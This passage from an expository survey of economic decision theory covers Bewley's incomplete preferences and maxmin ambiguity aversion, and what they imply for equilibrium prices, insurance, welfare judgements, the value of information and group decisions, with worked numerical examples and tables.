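Rigotti and Shannon (2005) proved that this indeterminacy is general when people have Bewley's preferences. Whatever people own at the start, a range of prices and allocations can be in equilibrium. The equilibria vary continuously with the underlying data, so adding a little ambiguity to a standard economy changes its predictions only a little. Rigotti and Shannon also give conditions under which people do not trade some assets at all. Beissner and Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency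 of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, add that all equilibria in that model are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

By contrast, Rigotti and Shannon (2012), in *Sharing risk and ambiguity*, show that equilibria are generically determinate in common models of ambiguity aversion with complete preferences. Outside exceptional cases, each equilibrium price is isolated from the others rather than part of a continuous range.

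The red-ball market is an example of an exceptional case. If nobody starts with any of the asset, maxmin traders all stay out, and any price from 0.3 to 0.6 is an equilibrium. But if someone owns even a tiny amount, the price has to fall to 0.3 before anyone will hold it, whereas in the Bewley market the range of equilibrium prices remains.

Indeterminate prices are therefore not a sure sign of incomplete preferences. *Intertemporal asset pricing under Knightian uncertainty* (1994) found that a continuum of equilibria can also arise with beliefs of Gilboa and Schmeidler's kind, and Beissner and Zierhut report a result by Mandler that the indeterminacy can be robust when people have access to a production technology. A single observed price is even less informative, because ordinary disagreement about the odds would explain it equally well. Dana and Riedel prove that, as long as everyone's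 consumption stays safely above zero, each equilibrium among people with Bewley's preferences is also an equilibrium among people who each have one prior from their set.

### Why people stay uninsured

Suppose one farmer's crop is worth 1 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise, and a neighbour's is worth 1 if the ball is not red. The two crops are always worth 1 in total, so the farmers could remove all their uncertainty by pooling them and each taking a fixed share.

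| | Red farmer accepts more than | Neighbour accepts more than | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin rule | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes, for instance on 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Unanimity rule with inertia | 0.6 | 0.7 | No, since the shares would exceed 1 |

Dana and Riedel study two people whose incomes also offset each other exactly, but depend partly on a known risk and partly on an ambiguous source. With maxmin preferences, the two insure fully against both. With Bewley's preferences and inertia, they still insure fully against the known risk, because they agree on its odds. But with enough ambiguity, full insurance against the ambiguous source is no longer an equilibrium, and there is one in which they do not insure against it at all. Each person has some optimistic prior under which their own uncertain income is worth keeping.

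This result depends on inertia. Without it, full insurance is also an equilibrium as long as the two people share a prior, because neither considers any affordable alternative better. Assuming incomplete preferences is therefore not enough to predict that insurance markets will fail.

The uninsured farmers' situation is inefficient under maxmin preferences, because both prefer the fixed shares, but efficient under Bewley's preferences, because under any one prior a deal that gives one farmer more gives the other less. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008) prove in *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade* that, for a broad class of convex preferences, when total income is certain, full insurance is efficient exactly when people share some belief. The same condition holds for Bewley's preferences, but many other allocations are then efficient as well.

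Dana and Riedel tentatively suggest that trading could fall sharply if regulators let a bank make a trade only when it improves the bank's position under every stress test. Such a rule works like unanimity with inertia. They favour worst-case rules but call for more research. Their argument applies to tests that compare a trade with the bank's current position. A test that only requires the bank to survive each scenario is closer to the maxmin rule.

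### More and less incomplete preferences

Karni and Vierø ask how such behaviour changes as preferences become more incomplete. By their definition, one person's beliefs about an event are more incomplete than another's if the first person leaves a bet on the event unranked against every known chance that the second does, and possibly against more. This means the first person's range of probabilities must contain the second's. They define more incomplete tastes in the same way, using comparisons between a lottery and sure sums. These definitions leave many pairs of people uncompared, such as two people with ranges of 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.5, so Karni and Vierø also compare people by the widths of their ranges alone.

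For small gambles, the width of the taste gap is approximately

½ × (variance of the gamble) × (highest risk aversion − lowest risk aversion),

where risk aversion is the Arrow–Pratt measure −u″/u′, taken at the gamble's average payoff. What matters is how far apart the person's utility functions are, and adding more functions in between changes nothing.

They then consider an investor choosing between two securities, one paying $1 if the ball is red and the other $1 if it is not. Suppose the investor's only utility function is √x, each security costs 50 cents and there is $100 to spend. If red has a probability of 0.3, the best portfolio contains about 31 red securities and 169 of the others. If the probability is 0.6, it contains about 138 red securities and 62 of the others. An investor whose priors range from 0.3 to 0.6 might choose any portfolio between these two. If the priors range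 from 0.4 to 0.5, the investor would buy from about 62 to 100 red securities. A maxmin investor with either range would buy 100 of each.

Karni and Vierø call the size of this set unpredictability. They measure inertia by the range of prices at which an investor keeps an existing portfolio. The table gives this range for an investor with priors from 0.3 to 0.6 who holds 40 red securities and 10 of the others. The prices are for one red security when buying one of each costs $1 in total.

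| Utility functions | Keeps the portfolio at prices from |
|---|---|
| x | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| √x | 0.18 to 0.43 |
| x and √x | 0.18 to 0.60 |

With equal holdings, all three investors would have the range from 0.30 to 0.60, which is their range of probabilities. An economist who inferred beliefs from the uneven portfolio would get them wrong for two of the three. A maxmin investor with the utility function √x would keep the uneven portfolio at only one price, about 0.18, because maxmin preferences produce inertia only when the investor is fully hedged.

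Karni and Vierø prove that if both beliefs and tastes are more incomplete, unpredictability and inertia are at least as great. If only one is more incomplete, inertia can be greater or smaller. Conversely, someone who shows more inertia at every portfolio must have more incomplete beliefs.

### Forced choices as evidence of welfare

Economists often treat a choice as evidence of what is good for the person who made it. The Bewley trader who owns the red-ball asset refuses to sell it at 0.5. If their preferences were complete, this refusal would show that forcing them to sell at 0.5 could not benefit them. But if the same person started with cash, they would refuse to buy the asset at 0.5, and by the same reasoning it would be worth no more than that to them. The forced sale changes their expected wealth by anything from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.2, depending on which of their probabilities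 is used, so their preferences do not determine whether the sale is good for them.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that choices people make without a clear preference should not automatically count in welfare assessments. The trader's case supports this conclusion, since the choice depends on what the person happened to own.

If people never choose against their preferences, the refusal still shows that the owner does not strictly prefer 0.5 to the asset. Treating the two as equally good would be a further mistake, because a payment of 0.51 would then count as an improvement, even though it is a loss of 0.09 under the highest prior.

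A defender of forced choice can argue that how someone chooses when their preferences are incomplete may itself deserve respect. A person who takes known odds whenever they cannot justify the alternative may have thought about this policy and approve of it. If so, they should make the same choice whichever option they start with, and stand by it when someone explains the alternatives. A choice that passes both tests is better evidence of such approval than one that changes with the default.

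Economists also face a practical limit on how many choices they can discard. Participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment rarely said "I don't know", and the two economists expect forced choices to approximate tastes fairly well in such simple tasks. Economists have a strong case for setting a choice aside when they have separate evidence of a gap in the person's preferences, but not when they merely find the choice inconvenient.

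### When information helps

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude from their example of the undecided insurance buyers that a policy of informing people about the risk of illness may help those with imprecise beliefs but would not help those with imprecise tastes.

Suppose someone has $100,000 and can buy an insurance policy that covers the full $64,000 an illness would cost them. The table shows the most it is worth paying for the policy if their utility is √x, where x is their total wealth.

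| Utility function | Risk of 25 per cent | Risk of 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| x | $16,000 | $32,000 |
| √x | $19,000 | $36,000 |

At a premium of $18,000, three different customers have no preference between buying and not buying. A study then shows that the risk is 25 per cent.

| Customer | Before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Utility x, risk between 25 and 50 per cent | Undecided | Declines the policy |
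| Utilities x and √x, risk known to be 25 per cent | Undecided | Undecided |
| Utilities x and √x, risk between 25 and 50 per cent | Undecided | Undecided |

The customer with both kinds of imprecision has learned enough to narrow the range of acceptable premiums from $16,000–$36,000 to $16,000–$19,000, but the premium is still within that range. If the insurer charged less than $16,000, all three customers would buy.

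Information can sometimes help a person whose gap comes entirely from tastes. Suppose the customer who knows that their risk is 25 per cent takes a medical test, and the result raises it to 50 per cent. Buying now has the higher expected utility under both utility functions. The test settles the choice by changing the gamble, though the customer's attitude to risk is as unsettled as before. More evidence that the risk was 25 per cent would not have helped. An adviser could find out which kind of help is needed by asking whether the customer would know what to do if told the exact risk.

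Changing one's mind after receiving information does not show that one's preferences were incomplete. A maxmin customer with utility x and a probability range of 25 to 50 per cent uses the 50 per cent figure to evaluate going uninsured, so they buy the policy at $18,000 without hesitation, but they would cancel it after the study.

Information can also make beliefs less precise. In an example from Karni and Vierø, a ball is blue, green or yellow, with probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3 for blue, from 0 to 1/3 for green and from 1/3 to 2/3 for yellow. If the person learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every prior by Bayes' rule, the probability of blue ranges from 1/2 to 1, so the width of the range grows from 1/3 to 1/2. Learning that the ball is not green would have left the range for blue unchanged.

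Beissner and Zierhut examine whether a different updating method could prevent news from making known probabilities ambiguous. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the probability of red is known at first but becomes ambiguous when the person learns that the ball is not yellow. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the person keeps only the priors that made the news most likely. In this example, only the prior with 45 black balls remains, so red has a probability of exactly 0.4.

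This removes the ambiguity but can upset the person's plans. Someone with Bewley's preferences did not rank red-or-yellow against black-or-yellow before the news and may have planned on red, but now strictly prefers black. Updating every prior by Bayes' rule avoids such reversals. Beissner and Zierhut prove that no method consistent with Bayes' rule can guarantee both removing the ambiguity and avoiding reversals.

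### Decisions for a group

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the standard account of how a group can combine its members' preferences to make a decision. If every member and the group itself maximise expected utility, and the group respects every preference that all its members share, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended this theorem in 2015 to groups whose members each have several utility functions. As Kurata and Nakamura (2026) explain in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, the group may also have several utility functions, and each must be a weighted sum of functions taken one from each member's set. If the group only has to be indifferent when all its members are, some weights can be negative, so the group may go against what everyone prefers.

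Under this extension, the group can rank options that none of its members rank. Suppose two members each have both utility functions, x and √x, so neither member ranks a coin flip for $100 against a sure $36. A planner who uses only x respects every preference the members share, yet ranks the flip above the $36.

Kurata and Nakamura therefore add a second principle. If no member considers one option at least as good as another, the group should not do so either. For example, if some members prefer policy A to policy B and the rest reserve judgement, the group may prefer A or reserve judgement, but it may not rank B at least as high as A. If there are two outcomes that all the members' utility functions rank the same way, the principle holds exactly when, for every choice of one function from each member's set, the group's set contains some weighted sum of the chosen functions. Together with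 Harsanyi's requirement, the principle implies that if all the members have the same set of utility functions, the group must have that set too.

In the example, the planner must now leave the flip and the $36 unranked. This represents the members' preferences accurately but doesn't help the group if it has to choose. The principle allows one member to decide for everyone, since the group could adopt that member's single utility function and give the others zero weight.

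The problem is harder when beliefs are imprecise. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* restates a 2016 theorem by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon about members with Bewley's preferences. The group's utility function is again a weighted sum, but each of its priors must belong to the prior set of every member with a positive weight. The theorem assumes that each member cares about some pair of outcomes that leaves all the others indifferent. If one member's probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 and another's from 0.4 to 0.6, the group can use priors from 0.4 to 0.5. If the ranges are 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.6, it has to give one member zero weight.

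The two members in the second case would bet against each other on red at a price of 0.45. Each expects to gain at least 0.05, but only because they hold beliefs that cannot both be right, since under any single probability one member's expected gain is the other's expected loss.

The 2026 version of the paper shows that the difficulty remains when members treat some priors as more plausible than others, as in Faro's model. The group can give everyone a positive weight only if there is a prior that all members consider most plausible. Two members whose best guesses are 0.50 and 0.51 fail this condition even if both take the whole range from 0.3 to 0.6 seriously. Members who disagree about the odds therefore have a reason to compare evidence before they vote, since it may lead them to a common prior. When they disagree only about tastes, the group can respect all their shared preferences without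 resolving that disagreement, but it still has to choose the weights.
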